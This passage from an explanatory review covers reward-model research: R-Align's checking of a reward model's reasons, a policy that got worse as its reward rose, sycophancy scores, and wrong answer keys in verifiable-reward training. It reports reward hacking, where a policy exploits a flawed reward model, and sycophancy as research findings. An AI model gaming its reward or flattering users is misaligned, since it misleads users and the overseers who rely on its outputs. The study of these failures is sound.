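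Claude also judged both policies less sycophantic with the edited rewards. This is compatible with what Fein and colleagues found, because a policy could score lower on sycophancy and also become less willing to agree with users who are right. Claude is also an AI system, so its judgments may differ from those of users.

### Checking reasons as well as verdicts

Removing style after training requires a list of features to remove. Another approach is to teach a reward model the reasons for a preference. Generative reward models write an analysis of two answers before naming the better one. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user has frozen during a presentation, and the better answer offers sympathy and practical advice in a bulleted list. The reward model chooses that answer because of the bullets. Its verdict is right, but it could later reward a bulleted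 answer that lacks the sympathy.

Lai and colleagues compared two generative reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, that had nearly equal accuracy on three benchmarks. On HelpSteer3, a dataset with human comments, Qwen3-14B's reasons for its correct verdicts did not match the reference reasons 40.0% of the time, compared with 59.0% for RRM-32B. A policy trained with Qwen3-14B as its reward model improved, while one trained with RRM-32B got worse even as its reward rose.

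Their method, R-Align, trains a generative reward model with reinforcement learning. The reward model gets one point only if its verdict is correct and a second AI system finds that its analysis contains the main reasons in a reference. The table compares R-Align on HelpSteer3 with ordinary training, which rewards any correct verdict. The last column shows the average score across eight benchmarks for a Qwen3-8B policy trained with each reward model. Before this training, the policy averaged 53.9.

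| Reward model | Correct verdicts | Correct verdicts with mismatched reasons | Policy's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no further training | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

Training on verdicts alone made the reward model slightly more accurate but its reasons worse. Across seven reward models, the share of cases with both a correct verdict and matching reasons correlated at 0.95 with the policy's average, compared with 0.37 for accuracy alone. The sample was small and included the models that Lai and colleagues had trained.

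With a smaller R-Align reward model, however, the policy's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 32.0 to 26.9, compared with a fall to 30.3 after training on verdicts alone. Most of the gains were on benchmarks of general conversation. Scores in mathematics and science usually fell slightly below those of the starting policy, though usually by less with R-Align than with training on verdicts alone.

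R-Align also relies on the original verdicts being right. For most of the data, Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference reasons after seeing which answer had won, and was told to justify that choice. If raters had preferred a confident wrong answer, Gemini might have written a plausible justification for their mistake. HelpSteer3 is less prone to this problem because its references summarise comments from people. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that such data is scarce, and that two people can have different good reasons for the same choice.

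### Answer keys can be wrong too

Headings and a confident tone don't affect a program that checks answers against a key, but the key may be wrong. Some researchers have reported that this hardly matters. According to Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, one team found that a model trained entirely on wrong keys scored within 5% of one trained on correct keys when both were tested on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Another team reported large gains even with 40% of the rewards randomly flipped.

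Zhu and Kang re-examined the first team's data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checking program had not recognised the same answer in a different format. They removed the problems with correct keys using GPT-5 Pro and manual checks, which left 12,769 problems with wrong keys. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these. Its accuracy was 9.0% lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct keys, and 8.5% to 10.0% lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its final answer in a box. When the keys were random numbers, the model was worse after training than before.

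The damage grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5% at a noise level of 10% to 9.8% when all the keys were wrong. At a noise level of 50%, Zhu and Kang tried five improved training algorithms, including one that corrects rewards for a known error rate. None did appreciably better than the basic algorithm, and on MATH-500 all five did more than 3% worse than training on correct keys.

The finding about flipped rewards may still hold for the kind of error studied. If each reward flips independently, the errors can average out over many attempts at a question. A wrong answer key, however, rejects the correct answer on every attempt. The wrong keys here were also mistakes that the same language model had made earlier, so training rewarded it for repeating them.

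Zhu and Kang also tested real human errors, using BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with human-written database queries. They checked 600 examples by hand and corrected 372. Across five language models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones. The models therefore tolerated many wrong answer keys, but correcting the keys improved accuracy, which changes to the algorithm had not done in the mathematics experiments. Writing a wrong query is a different kind of mistake from voting for the more confident answer, so errors in human preferences may cause a larger or smaller loss.
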